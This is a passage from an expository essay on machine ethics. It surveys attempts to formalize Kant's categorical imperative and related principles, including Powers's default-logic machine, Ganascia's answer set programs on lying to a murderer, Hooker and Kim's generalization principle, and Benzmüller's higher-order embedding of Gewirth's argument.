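Alice ends with the 5 she started with. If she stole to get richer, universal theft has defeated her purpose, which is the contradiction Korsgaard looks for. If she stole to make Bob poorer, she has succeeded, since Bob has gone from 10 to 5. The plan and the resulting worlds are the same in both cases, so an extensional model cannot give Alice different verdicts. To distinguish the cases, one would have to add her purpose to the plan.

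Leaving purposes out also has advantages. Karli cannot change the verdict on her false promise by describing it differently, because every description with the same effects gives the same function. A killer's motive is also irrelevant, so a standard that counts death as a loss and forbids losses will forbid even killing out of revenge, which is the hard case for the practical reading.

This makes the model resemble theories that judge acts by their consequences. Diekmann proves that, for a finite population, the model's golden rule matches a form of utilitarianism in which an act scores 1 for each person whose standard it meets and −∞ for each whose standard it violates. An act is right if the total is at least 0, so a single violation outweighs any number of benefits. Ordinary utilitarianism would let a large enough benefit to others make up for Bob's loss. Diekmann concludes from the proof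 that the basic definitions already rule out a formalization in Kant's strict sense.

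## Default rules and background knowledge: Powers's Kantian machine

Diekmann's model leaves out the universalized world. Almost two decades earlier, Thomas Powers had asked what kind of reasoning a machine would need to run Kant's own test. Powers (2011), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, an essay that first appeared in 2006, compares three accounts of how the categorical imperative works:

- Mere consistency: the machine deduces actions from facts and rejects maxims that lead to a contradiction.
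- Commonsense practical reasoning: the machine also uses rules that hold normally but have exceptions.
- Coherence: the machine checks whether a new maxim fits the maxims it has already accepted.

Powers did not build any of these machines. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) point out in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* that he gave no detailed formalization either. They concluded at the time that formalizing Kant's first formula "in effect remains an open problem". One has to fill in the details to see how each account would treat Karli's false promise.

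### Mere consistency

Powers had already proposed this kind of test in *Deontological Machine Ethics*. The machine stores maxims as general rules, along with facts about the situation, and checks them for contradictions. One way to get three verdicts from a single check is to forbid an act if the maxim of doing it is inconsistent, require it if the maxim of omitting it is inconsistent, and permit it otherwise.

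Powers worried that such a test might be vacuous because it "would do no more than forbid obviously contradictory maxims". An example of an obviously contradictory maxim is "I will repay all my loans and leave this one unpaid". Nobody can do what it describes, so forbidding it never stops anyone. Karli's maxim, by contrast, becomes

∀x (N(x) → F(x))

or "everyone who needs money makes a false promise". This formula is consistent, since it contains nothing about lenders or what they believe. A formula in which everyone who needs money kills a rich neighbour is consistent too.

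Powers's "buttressing" rules could supply the missing step from universal lying to disbelief. But the rule "nobody ever deceives anyone" would also contradict Karli's maxim. A consistency checker treats the two rules the same way, even though the second assumes what the test was supposed to prove.

### Promises are normally believed

Even non-moral rules cause trouble if they have exceptions. Karli's plan depends on people believing promises, but the rule "people believe every promise" is false. Suppose Tom once cheated Jan, who no longer believes him. This contradicts the rule, so the program would find a contradiction whichever maxim it tested, and would condemn them all. If the designer deletes the rule, the program cannot infer that Karli's promise will work.

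A nonmonotonic logic can keep both the rule and the exception, because a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. According to Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, the formalism suited to Powers's commonsense account is default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980. As the teaching notes *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* set out, a default rule has a prerequisite, one or more justifications, and a conclusion:

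prerequisite : justification / conclusion

One may draw the conclusion if the prerequisite holds and the justification is consistent with everything else one accepts. The word "justification" is misleading, because one needs no evidence for it, only a lack of evidence against it. The rule about promises becomes

x makes a promise : lenders believe x / lenders believe x

Add the strict rule that people get a loan if and only if lenders believe them. The false promise then works out as follows:

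1. Karli makes a promise. Nothing implies that lenders disbelieve her, so the program concludes that they believe her and that she gets the money.
2. The designer adds that Tom and nine other people have broken their promises and that lenders no longer believe them. The default no longer applies to those ten, but it still applies to Karli.
3. The designer universalizes the maxim, so that everyone who needs money promises falsely, and adds the strict background fact that in this case lenders believe none of them. Disbelief in Karli now follows. The justification fails, and the program withdraws the conclusion that she gets the money.

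No contradiction appears in step 3. Default logic avoids contradictions by giving up conclusions, so a test that rejects a maxim only when a contradiction appears would pass Karli's. The designer needs a different rule, such as rejecting a maxim if the act achieves its purpose in the actual world but not in the universalized world. This rule is close to Korsgaard's practical reading. The comparison with the actual world matters because, if lenders already knew Karli as a cheat, her plan would fail whether or not anyone else adopted it.

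The default also continues to apply when it shouldn't. The background fact in step 3 applies only if everyone who needs money lies. If nine in ten do, the program still concludes that lenders will believe Karli, although real lenders would have become suspicious well before that. "Normally" doesn't specify a proportion, so a designer who wants a threshold has to add one, much as Olson later needs quantifiers such as "most".

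Defaults also make the computation harder. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, quote Powers's remark that rules are "(for the most part) computationally tractable". In ordinary first-order logic, a program can eventually find any contradiction that exists. But each use of a default requires checking that its justification is consistent with the program's other rules and facts, and no procedure can always complete that check. With defaults, a prohibition can therefore be as hard to establish as a permission, unless the designer restricts the language.

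### When defaults conflict

The strict fact in step 3 is doubtful as well, because a few gullible lenders might remain even in a world of universal false promising. Suppose the designer replaces it with another default: "if everyone who needs money promises falsely, lenders normally disbelieve them". In the universalized world there are now two defaults about Karli, and using either of them blocks the other. Reiter called a stable set of conclusions an extension, and this set of rules has two:

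- Lenders believe Karli, she gets the money, and her maxim passes.
- Lenders disbelieve Karli, she gets nothing, and her maxim fails.

A skeptical reasoner accepts only what is true in every extension, so it reaches no verdict on Karli's maxim. A credulous reasoner picks one extension, but the logic does not determine which. The designer could remove the conflict by giving priority to the more specific rule, or by adding "not everyone who needs money promises falsely" as a second justification to the rule that lenders normally believe promises. Either change is reasonable and gives Kant's verdict, but a designer who already knows that verdict may accept the change too readily.

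Some sets of rules have no extension. Suppose people who need money promise falsely as long as it is consistent to assume that lenders trust them, and lenders stop trusting them if they do. Applying the first rule leads to false promises and then to distrust, which contradicts the assumption the rule depends on. But if the rule is not applied, nothing contradicts the assumption of trust, so the rule must be applied. This resembles Kant's claim that the maxim of false promising would destroy itself as a universal law, and it may be the closest thing in default logic to his contradiction.

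However, a missing extension does not always indicate a prohibition. Suppose people go to a quiet beach as long as it is consistent to assume that it is not crowded, and it is crowded if they all go. These rules have no extension for the same reason, but nobody has done anything wrong. If they were among the background rules, the program would find no extension for any maxim.

### Coherence with earlier commitments

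On Powers's coherence account, the machine stores the maxims it has accepted. When given a new maxim, the machine checks whether the enlarged set is consistent and, if not, works out what to change. Powers compares this to belief revision, the theory of how to change one's beliefs after learning something that contradicts them.

Suppose the machine has accepted the maxim "I repay what I borrow". The maxim of false promising contradicts it, so the machine must reject one of the two. Under the standard theory of belief revision, it would always accept the new information and drop old beliefs as needed to stay consistent. That is sensible for evidence, since someone who sees a black swan should stop believing that all swans are white. It is wrong for maxims, because Karli's plan to cheat Jan would displace her commitment to repay. Giving priority to older maxims would protect that commitment,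 but it would also protect fraud if the machine had accepted fraud first.

Dyoub and colleagues note that it is unclear how a machine would carry out such an update. The coherence check also covers only one agent's maxims. A swindler's maxims can be consistent with each other, and the check does not test what would happen if everyone adopted them. A coherence test therefore could not replace Kant's test, but it could add to it by catching agents who hold incompatible maxims that each pass on their own.

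### Lying to a murderer

Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, went further than Powers by writing programs. They use answer set programming, a practical way to run rules with exceptions. A typical rule has the form "conclude H if A holds and the program cannot derive B". Software called a solver finds the answer sets, which are stable sets of conclusions much like extensions in default logic.

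The test case comes from a dispute between Kant and the French writer Benjamin Constant. A murderer asks you where your friend is, and the friend is hiding in your house. Kant held that you must tell the truth even then. Constant replied that you don't owe the truth to someone who does not deserve it. Ganascia encoded both positions, along with a procedure based on Aristotle that chooses the least unjust act:

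| Program | Evaluative premise | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Lying and murder are both bad | Truth in half of the answer sets, a lie in the other half |
| Aristotle, with a preference | A lie is better than a murder | Lie |
| Kant | An ideal world contains someone people can trust | Truth |
| Constant | People do not deserve a truth whose worst consequence is worse than a lie | Lie |

The Aristotelian program compares the worst consequences of the available acts. It contains the facts that telling the truth leads to a murder and that lying and murder are bad, but no ranking of lying against murder, so it is indeterminate in the same way as a pair of conflicting defaults. Ganascia had to enter the ranking by hand to remove the answer sets in which you betray your friend.

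The Kantian program contains no ranking of acts. In simplified notation, its main rules are:

- lies(P) ← lies(I): if I adopt the maxim of lying when someone questions me, so does every person P.
- untrusted(P) ← lies(P): nobody can trust a person with that maxim.
- trusted(P) ← not untrusted(P): people can trust P unless the program derives otherwise.
- ideal ← trusted(P): the world is ideal if people can trust at least one person.
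- ← not ideal: discard every answer set in which the world is not ideal.

If I adopt the maxim of lying, everyone does, so nobody can trust anyone and the last rule discards the answer set. I have to give the murderer some answer, so the only option left is to tell the truth. The program still allows individual liars. Ganascia considers adding a rule that Peter lies whenever the truth would lead to a murder, and its only effect is that I cannot trust Peter.

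The listing in the paper contains a one-word slip. The rule "ideal ← not trusted(P)" makes a world ideal if it contains somebody people cannot trust, so the program as written would discard truth-telling and keep the lie. Ganascia's explanation of the rule makes the intended version clear.

Even in that version, the program rejects universal lying because the designer has declared a world without trust unacceptable, not because it finds a contradiction in Kant's sense. Mill thought Kant was really using this kind of reasoning. On the practical reading, distrust would matter because it stops the lie from working, but the program has no rule connecting the murderer's trust to your friend's survival, and the maxim does not include the purpose of saving the friend. To forbid killing, the designer would have to add another condition on ideal worlds.

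The choice of maxim in the encoding also decides the case. In the Kantian program, "tell" has an argument for the speaker but none for the listener, because Ganascia takes Kant to regard speech as a public act. So nobody can adopt the maxim "lie to murderers who are looking for their victims". If everyone acted on that narrower maxim, murderers would have reason to doubt the answers they got, but everyone else could still trust each other. The premise about ideal worlds would then give no reason to forbid the lie.

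Constant's program does take the listener into account. As Ganascia stresses, it selects the lie although no one has specified that lying is better than denouncing someone. But its rule about who deserves the truth compares lying with the worst consequence of telling the truth. For that comparison, the program needs the earlier assumption that murder is worse than anything not specifically ranked below it, which is the kind of value judgment the Kantian program was meant to avoid.

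### Testing laws instead of maxims

In *Rightful Machines*, Ava Thomas Wright (2018) objects that Ganascia's encoding does not properly separate ethics from what Kant calls right, the duties a state may enforce. Duties of right concern only outward behaviour. A borrower who repays a loan for fear of a lawsuit has met the legal duty as fully as one who repays out of respect for the promise. These duties are easier to specify because a program can apply them without information about anyone's maxim.

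Wright (2023), in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, uses answer set programming to check whether enforceable laws are consistent with one another. Kant wrote that a conflict of obligations "is not even conceivable". Wright reads this as a requirement that legal systems should meet, since actual laws can conflict. For example, a state may require drivers to stop at stop signs and forbid them to stop in front of military bases, and then a local agency may put a stop sign in front of a base.

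Standard deontic logic has an axiom that rules out such conflicts, but dropping it does not help much. If the driver ought to stop, Op, and ought not to stop, O¬p, the two obligations combine into O(p ∧ ¬p). Anything follows from p ∧ ¬p, and in this logic whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. The driver would be obliged to do everything, including stealing a car. Some logicians have weakened the rules to prevent this, but Wright objects that their systems leave the conflict unresolved.

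Wright's main example has one statute that requires courts to punish anyone who intentionally kills a person and another that forbids punishing minors. If a minor has killed someone, the rules have two extensions, and the court must punish the killer in only one of them. Skeptical reasoning, which is how programmers usually read answer sets, shows only that a minor has killed someone. This doesn't help a court, which must either punish the killer or not. Wright therefore proposes a program that lists the answer sets and then requires the court to choose exactly one. If punishment means prison, a duty to imprison the killer follows from only one of the choices. The court could also repair the law, for example by limiting the homicide statute to adults.

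This is a good use of the technique, because a conflict between statutes is a defect that a solver can find and a court has the authority to resolve. But it is a different test from universalizability, since a legal code could consistently allow everyone to make false promises. In Wright's account, justice requires both that laws be consistent and that a whole people could consent to them. Kant thought a people could not consent to a law that reserved the highest rank for a hereditary class. Wright's essay *Rightful Machines*, which has the same title as the thesis, suggests that a logic of belief revision may suit the task better than a nonmonotonic deontic logic. The objection about which maxim should give way has less force here, since courts and legislatures have recognized procedures for deciding between conflicting laws.

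### Who supplies the background facts?

A Kantian machine has no outside authority to resolve conflicts between its rules. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, quote Powers's view that deriving duties from Kant's rule "requires no special moral or intellectual intuition". They object that a Kantian moral agent must be able to choose the law over its own inclinations, and that a machine has no inclinations. This is a reason not to call the machine a moral agent, but a program could classify maxims correctly without being one. A more serious difficulty for Powers is that somebody has to choose the facts and defaults the derivation starts from, even if the derivation itself needs no intuition.

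That choice is hard because people learn what normally happens from the actual world, while Kant's test concerns a world in which one part of human behaviour has changed. If everyone who needs money promises falsely, the rule "Lenders normally want their money back" probably stays true, but "Lenders normally believe promises" probably does not. Observation alone cannot show which rules would still hold, because nobody has observed that world.

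Suppose one designer adds a rule that lenders who cannot trust promises normally stop lending. Another adds a rule that they normally charge everyone more interest, so that borrowers who repay cover the losses. Both rules are non-moral and describe what real lenders do. Under the first rule, Karli gets no money and her maxim fails. Under the second, she gets her loan and her maxim passes, since the higher rate doesn't matter to someone who never meant to repay. The designers have encoded the same moral principle but get opposite verdicts, and they would face the same disagreement if a language model supplied the rules.

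The designer also has to decide whether the program should use the facts or the agent's beliefs. Suppose Karli sincerely thinks that lenders would go on believing promises whatever happened. Her maxim then passes a test based on her beliefs, because she is naive. But a program that uses the facts may reject an agent's maxim because of a consequence of universal action that she could not have foreseen. Kant meant the test for agents examining their own maxims, which favours using their beliefs, but there is more reason to use the facts in a machine that advises people or checks their plans.

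## Whether one's reasons would survive if everyone acted on them: the test in modal logic

Hooker and Kim judge a plan by what the agent can rationally believe, not by what the agent actually believes or by the facts. Under their generalization principle, agents must be able to rationally believe that their reasons for an act are consistent with the assumption that everyone with those reasons acts the same way. In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Kim, Hooker and Donaldson restate the principle as a check on an AI system's rules.

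The principle applies to action plans, which have the form "if these reasons apply, do this". An action plan is roughly a maxim, but Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, avoids Kant's word because it tends to bring in Kantian ideas the theory doesn't need. The reasons are whatever the agent takes to justify the act, so they can include circumstances and purposes. Karli's reasons might be that she needs money and that a false promise will get it.

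### The formula

Let C(a) be the conjunction of agent a's reasons, and A(a) the act. The plan is written C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), and in the 2021 version it is generalizable if and only if

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The parts translate as follows:

- C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x): person x regards reasons C as justifying act A. The arrow does not stand for logical implication.
- ∀x ( … ): everyone adopts the plan.
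- C(a) ∧ A(a): a's reasons still apply, and a does the act.
- P(S): S is physically possible.
- ◇ₐ S: a can rationally believe S. This is short for ¬□ₐ¬S, where □ₐ S means that rationality requires a to believe S.

In words, a can rationally believe it possible for everyone to adopt the plan while a's reasons still apply and a acts on them.

The 2018 version has "only if" in place of "if and only if", so a plan that fails the condition is not generalizable, but a plan that meets it may not be generalizable either. The 2021 version corrects this. Even in that version, generalizability is only a necessary condition for being ethical, so the formula can rule plans out but cannot establish that an act is permissible.

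The ◇ₐ at the front of the formula means that uncertainty is resolved in the agent's favor. Suppose the evidence leaves open whether lenders would stop lending or raise their interest rates if everyone made false promises. Karli can then rationally believe that they would raise their rates, so her plan passes. If the formula began with □ₐ instead, her plan would fail under the same uncertainty.

### A stolen watch, and a lie to the police

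Suppose a customer sees watches in an open case, with no guards or cameras nearby, and steals one. Kim and colleagues write the plan with two reasons:

- C₁(a): a would like to have an item on display in a shop.
- C₂(a): a can get away with stealing it.

Let A₁(a) mean that a steals the item. The condition becomes

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A₁(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a) )

Many other customers would like a watch and could take one. If they all adopted the plan, the shop would put the watches under glass and install a security system, making C₂(a) false. The customer cannot rationally believe otherwise, so the plan fails the test.

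Hooker's *Doing Ethics with Our Brains* applies the principle to a student who cheats on an exam because she can get away with it and a good grade will help her find a good job. If every such student cheated, either the school would crack down or grades would become meaningless. Either outcome would remove one of her reasons for cheating.

A lie can pass the test. In the same essay, Hooker considers the people who hid Anne Frank's family and told the police that they did not know where the family was. If everyone in their position lied, the police would probably stop believing such answers, but they still wouldn't learn where anyone was hiding, so the reason for lying survives. Ganascia's Kantian program, whose maxims contain no purposes, required the truth in a similar case. Hooker's example passes because the purpose of the lie is concealment. A lie meant to send the police to another address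 would fail, because it works only if they believe it.

Hooker and Kim derive the principle from what they call the universality of reason, which holds that reasons that justify an act for me justify it for anyone to whom they apply. This is the impartiality of Kroy's formula, and the thief can accept it by agreeing that anyone who can get away with stealing may steal. If shops then tighten their security, that judgment no longer applies to anyone, but it is still consistent. The conflict arises because the formula also requires C(a) ∧ A(a), so the thief's reasons must still hold after everyone has adopted the plan. Korsgaard's practical reading explains this requirement better than impartiality does, because on her reading the agent wills both the purpose and the universalized world.

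Reading P as "physically possible" also causes a problem. The laws of physics allow a shop to leave its watches in an open case while customers carry them off. They also allow a world in which everyone has adopted the thief's plan but nobody else wants a watch. The theft would therefore pass the test if P were taken literally. P has to mean something closer to "possible given how many people have these reasons and how others would respond", so the formula needs the same kind of background facts as Powers's machine.

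### The ambulance driver's real reasons

An agent could try to pass the test by describing the plan more narrowly. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who turns on the siren and lights to reach an appointment, although there is no medical emergency. The plan appears to have three reasons:

- The driver is late for an appointment with the boss.
- The traffic is heavy enough to make the driver late without the siren.
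- The driver can get away with using it.

These circumstances are so rare that even if all ambulance drivers misused their sirens when they arose, this driver could still get away with it. Hooker and Kim accept that the plan would be generalizable if these were the driver's reasons.

They reply that these probably are not the real reasons. Suppose the driver would also use the siren when late to collect the children from day care. The boss is then irrelevant to the justification, and the first reason should be "it is really important to be on time". This broader plan fails because if all ambulance drivers acted on it, the city would start monitoring them, and this driver could no longer get away with it.

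Hooker and Kim therefore require a plan to be as general as it can be while still describing the agent's reasoning correctly. They state the requirement formally:

If C ⇒ A is an action plan, and C′ implies C but C does not imply C′, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan.

Here C′ is the narrower set of reasons. An agent who would act on C alone may not add further conditions to it.

Adding a condition to a plan is sometimes legitimate. In the 2021 version of the example, the plan is to use the siren whenever it gets the ambulance to its destination sooner. If ambulances did this on every trip, other drivers might learn to ignore the siren, and it would no longer save time. The narrower plan of using the siren only in emergencies passes the test, as it should. The extra condition is legitimate because a driver with this plan would not use the siren if there were no emergency.

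The requirement stops agents from misreporting their reasons, as long as someone can find out what they would do in other cases. It does not stop an agent whose reasons really are narrow. For a second driver, who is terrified of the boss and would never misuse the siren for anything else, the narrow plan is the most general correct description, so it passes. Both drivers make the same trip with the siren on, but the test condemns only the one who would also do it for the children.

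Generality can even help a wrongdoer pass the test. A thief who doesn't care about getting caught has C₁ as a reason but not C₂. Better security would not remove the desire for a watch, so the plan passes as long as stealing one remains possible. Nobody may add C₂ to make the plan fail, because it isn't one of the thief's reasons.

Machines raise a further difficulty because they follow whatever conditions the programmer wrote. If the rule mentions only appointments with the boss, the machine will never use the siren for day care, and observing it will not reveal any broader reason. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent, so one has to find out why the programmer considers the rule justified. The programmer cannot give the fact that the narrow version passes the test as a reason for using a siren.

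Olson omits circumstances to prevent tailoring, but plans to look for a safe way to add them in future work. The omission is a serious limitation, because "there is an emergency" is also a circumstance. An honest ambulance driver would have to express the emergency through the purpose, such as getting a patient to hospital in time.

### What ethics supplies and what data supply

Kim and colleagues call the condition for a particular plan its test proposition. Ethics determines that the theft is ethical only if its test proposition is true. Observation provides evidence about whether it is true, and Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react if theft became widespread.

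Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) divide the work this way because they think machines cannot learn what is right just by imitating people. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* discusses a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. On a crowded street in New York, it might have learned to jostle people instead. Under their proposal, data about people would be used only to predict how others would respond to a plan, while the principle would supply the moral standard. This meets the requirement that background facts be non-moral.

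The evidence may still be hard to interpret. Shop owners would have to predict their behaviour in a situation most have never faced, and they may disagree. Suppose seven in ten say they would install cameras. A thief could still get away with stealing from the other three. Kim and colleagues give no threshold at which believing in a successful theft becomes irrational, and a designer would need that threshold whether the estimates came from a survey or a language model.

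### Logical notation without a logic

Kim and colleagues write that they "merely borrow logical notation". They give no deductive system (rules for deriving one formula from another) and no formal semantics (the conditions under which a formula is true), and they consider both unnecessary for their project. Without them, a theorem prover cannot check the argument about the watch, because the step from the shop's response to the failure of the plan is stated only in English.

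The formula C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) means that x regards the reasons as justifying the act, so "everyone adopts the plan" does not formally imply that anyone steals. Hooker and Kim explain that adopting a plan includes deciding to act whenever the reasons apply. A theorem prover would need an axiom stating this and another connecting deciding to act with acting.

The authors do not present a running program either. Kim and colleagues say that generating test propositions automatically would be fairly straightforward, and they suggest using machine learning to judge whether the propositions are true. In the 2018 paper, humans still have to identify the most general plans and judge what it is rational to believe. Hooker and Kim propose an "ethical blocks world" as a next step, in which every agent has precisely defined plans and a computer can do the whole assessment. The name refers to the simple worlds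 of toy blocks that early AI researchers used.

In a contribution to *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), Hooker argues that the approach does not need nonmonotonic logic to handle exceptions, because the principles already take context into account and a test proposition states only the outcome of a reasoning process. But someone still has to do that reasoning, which uses rules with exceptions, such as "Shops normally respond to theft by improving security." Default logic was designed for such rules, and Hooker's approach leaves them outside the formalism.

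### Why murder needs a separate principle

Suppose Tom kills a man because the man wronged him and Tom wants him dead. If everyone with these reasons killed, Tom could still carry out his revenge, so his plan passes the generalization test unless his reasons also include getting away with it. Korsgaard's practical reading has the same difficulty with revenge.

Hooker puts murder under a principle of autonomy instead. Agents may not choose a plan if rationality requires them to believe that it is inconsistent with another agent's ethical action plan. Murder is inconsistent with every plan the victim has. Kim and colleagues also put enslavement and serious injury under this principle, and allow an exception for informed consent. They count a's plan as consistent with b's plan, C′(b) ⇒ b A′(b), when

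◇ₐ P( A(a) ∧ A′(b) ) ∨ ¬□ₐ P( C(a) ∧ C′(b) )

This means that agent a can rationally believe either that both acts are possible together or that the reasons for them cannot both apply. For example, agent b plans to cross the street to catch a bus if no cars are coming. b does not notice that a car is coming, and a pulls b back. The two acts conflict, but a's reason is that a car is coming, and b's plan applies only if none is. Pulling b back is therefore consistent with b's plan, even though a uses force.

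The argument for the principle again starts from the universality of reason. If Tom interferes with somebody's plans for certain reasons, that person could have the same reasons for interfering with his. Tom would then have to endorse interference with his own plan, and so, according to Hooker, he would be deciding not to do what he decides to do. The last step is doubtful, because Tom can accept that the other person would be justified in stopping him and still decide to go ahead.

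Another example shows how much depends on the meaning of P. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. Braking hard could cause a collision, but the driver can rationally believe that a safe stop is possible. Kim and colleagues count this as enough, even if a safe stop is improbable. Failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so the driver must brake. They point out that physics settles this case and that surveying drivers would be of little use. But if an improbable safe stop counts as possible, so does an improbably careless shop, and the watch thief's plan should pass too.

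The third principle requires that the agent be able to rationally believe that an act produces at least as much total expected utility as any available alternative that satisfies the other two principles. This can rule out a rich man's plan never to help anyone, even if everyone could adopt it and it does not interfere with anyone else's plans. The principle is stricter than Kant's imperfect duty to help because it does not allow the agent to choose a less beneficial act.

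Utility is not enough by itself either. Hooker's example is Ford's decision in the 1970s not to repair the Pinto's defective fuel tank. The repair would have cost $11 a car, or $137.5 million for 12.5 million cars, and Ford expected it to prevent 180 deaths. Ford put a monetary value on those lives and concluded that the repair cost more than it was worth. Hooker objects that Ford violated the autonomy of drivers and passengers who had not knowingly accepted the risk.

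The utility and autonomy principles depend on each other. The utility principle compares an act only with alternatives that respect autonomy, while the autonomy principle protects only ethical plans, which must satisfy the utility principle. Kim and colleagues say to apply the definition recursively, but this does not always settle which plans are ethical. Suppose Karli plans to practise the trumpet in a shared kitchen at noon, Jan plans to record an interview there at the same time, and both plans would do equally much good. If Karli's plan is ethical, Jan's interferes with it and is unethical, so Karli may ignore it. The same reasoning works with the names swapped. As with two conflicting defaults, there are two stable answers, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. A formal semantics would have to deal with such cases, which is a good reason to think the project needs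 one.

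## What a machine-checked proof of consistency shows: Gewirth's principle in higher-order logic

Researchers can give formulas like Hooker and Kim's a formal semantics without building a new prover for every moral logic. The computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller and his colleagues define the moral logic inside higher-order logic, which already has good provers, a method they call shallow semantical embedding. Their main example from ethics is Alan Gewirth's attempt to derive rights from the fact that people act for purposes.

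### Formulas as functions

In the embedding, a formula is a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. "Karli repays Jan" returns true at the worlds where she does. If λw means "the function that takes a world w to", the definitions for standard deontic logic are:

- ¬p is λw. ¬p(w).
- p ∧ q is λw. p(w) ∧ q(w).
- O p is λw. ∀v ( R(w, v) → p(v) ), where R(w, v) means that v is acceptable from the standpoint of w.

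A formula is valid if it returns true at every world. "Karli ought to repay Jan" is now an ordinary statement about worlds, so Isabelle can handle it without special rules for obligation. The method needs higher-order logic because quantifiers can range over people, purposes or properties.

No proof system is complete for higher-order logic under its standard interpretation, so the embedding uses a more permissive interpretation by the logician Leon Henkin, for which complete proof systems exist. Anything a prover establishes under Henkin's interpretation also holds under the standard one.

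An embedding is faithful if a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. In *A Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent prove by hand that their embedding of the deontic logic that the Gewirth formalization builds on is faithful.

### Why an obligation needs a context

Standard deontic logic breaks down when somebody has already violated an obligation. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, demonstrate this with an example from European data protection law. Let L mean that a company processes Peter's data lawfully, and D that it deletes them:

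1. The company ought to process the data lawfully: O L.
2. Under a contract, it ought to keep the data if it processes them lawfully: O(L → ¬D).
3. If it processes the data unlawfully, it ought to delete them: ¬L → O D.
4. It has processed them unlawfully: ¬L.

Premises 1 and 2 imply O¬D, while premises 3 and 4 imply OD. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both, so the premises are inconsistent and anything follows from them. For example, Isabelle proved that somebody ought to kill a woman called Mary.

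The duty to delete the data is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after another duty has been violated. Dyadic deontic logic handles such cases with conditional obligations, written O(p | q), which mean that p is obligatory given q. Lennart Åqvist's System E ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(p | q) is true if p holds in all the best worlds where q holds. The company can keep the data in the best worlds where processing is lawful and delete them in the best worlds where it is not. Nitpick found a model of the premises in this form and a countermodel to the claim about Mary.

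The Gewirth formalization uses a different dyadic logic, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which has no ranking. A function called ob takes a context, which is a set of worlds, and returns the propositions obligatory there. O(p | q) is true if ob returns p for the set of worlds where q holds. Each world w also has a set av(w) of worlds still open, and a set pv(w) that contains these and any others that are possible in a broader sense. A proposition is an actual obligation at w if ob returns it for av(w), and an ideal obligation if ob returns it for pv(w). In both cases the proposition must also be false at some world in the set. If Karli has gambled Jan's money away, repaying on time may still be an ideal obligation, but it is no longer an actual one.

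Five conditions govern ob:

- (a) Nothing impossible is obligatory.
- (b) Whether a proposition is obligatory in a context depends only on where it holds within that context.
- (c) If two propositions are obligatory in a context and can hold together there, their conjunction is obligatory.
- (d) If p is obligatory in a context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either p holds or the narrower context does not.
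- (e) What is obligatory in a context stays obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, describe their version of this logic as immune to the known contrary-to-duty paradoxes. But Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, derives an absurd result from conditions (b), (d) and (e), all of which they use. Let A be "Karli repays Jan" and B "Karli slaps Jan", and suppose that A is obligatory:

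1. By (e), A is obligatory in the narrower context "A or not B".
2. By (d), "A or B" is obligatory in the context of all worlds.
3. By (e), "A or B" is obligatory in the context "not A".
4. In that context, "A or B" holds exactly where B does, so by (b) B is obligatory given "not A".

If Karli fails to repay Jan, it follows that Karli ought to slap Jan and, by the same argument, that she ought not to. This is not a formal contradiction, because condition (c) combines only obligations that can be fulfilled together. A model finder can therefore confirm that the logic is consistent without revealing the problem.

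Carmo and Jones revised their conditions in 2022, but *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) finds a weaker form of the problem in the new version. Suppose a student who gets an A or a B ought to get the A, and one who gets a C or a D ought to get the C. It follows that a student who gets a B, C or D ought to get the C, although a B would be better. The proof assistant Lean has checked this proof.

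### LogiKEy and Lokhorst's meta-ethical robot

Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre turned the embedding technique into a method called LogiKEy, intended for controlling autonomous systems. It has three layers:

- The bottom layer contains deontic logics and combinations of them.
- The middle layer contains ethical or legal theories written in those logics.
- The top layer contains applications, such as a smart home that checks its handling of personal data against the law.

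The designer chooses a logic, embeds it, proves the embedding faithful and tests it on known paradoxes. The designer then formalizes a theory, examines what follows from it, and revises the theory or even the logic if the results don't match expectations. This method makes it easy to compare logics, but like Diekmann's revisions, it risks letting the designer fit the premises to the expected verdict.

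The Dutch philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst had proposed giving part of this job to the machine. In *Computational Meta-Ethics* (2011), he observed that a robot's rules may be inconsistent or incomplete, depending on the principles it reasons with. He therefore suggested that robots should be able to reason about their own moral reasoning, and sketched how they could do so with theorem-proving tools that philosophers had already used in metaphysics. Such a robot could discover that its rules conflict under one logic but not under another, but it would still need a reason to prefer one logic.

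### From acting for a purpose to having a right

Gewirth (1912–2004), an American philosopher, called his basic moral principle the Principle of Generic Consistency. It tells agents to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. Like Kant, he wanted to derive morality from reason alone, and his argument starts from a premise with no moral content. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth’s Proof*, follow a summary by the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld:

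1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. The purpose is good, in the sense that I value it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a claim right to them, so other people ought not to interfere.
6. Every agent who acts for purposes therefore has this right.

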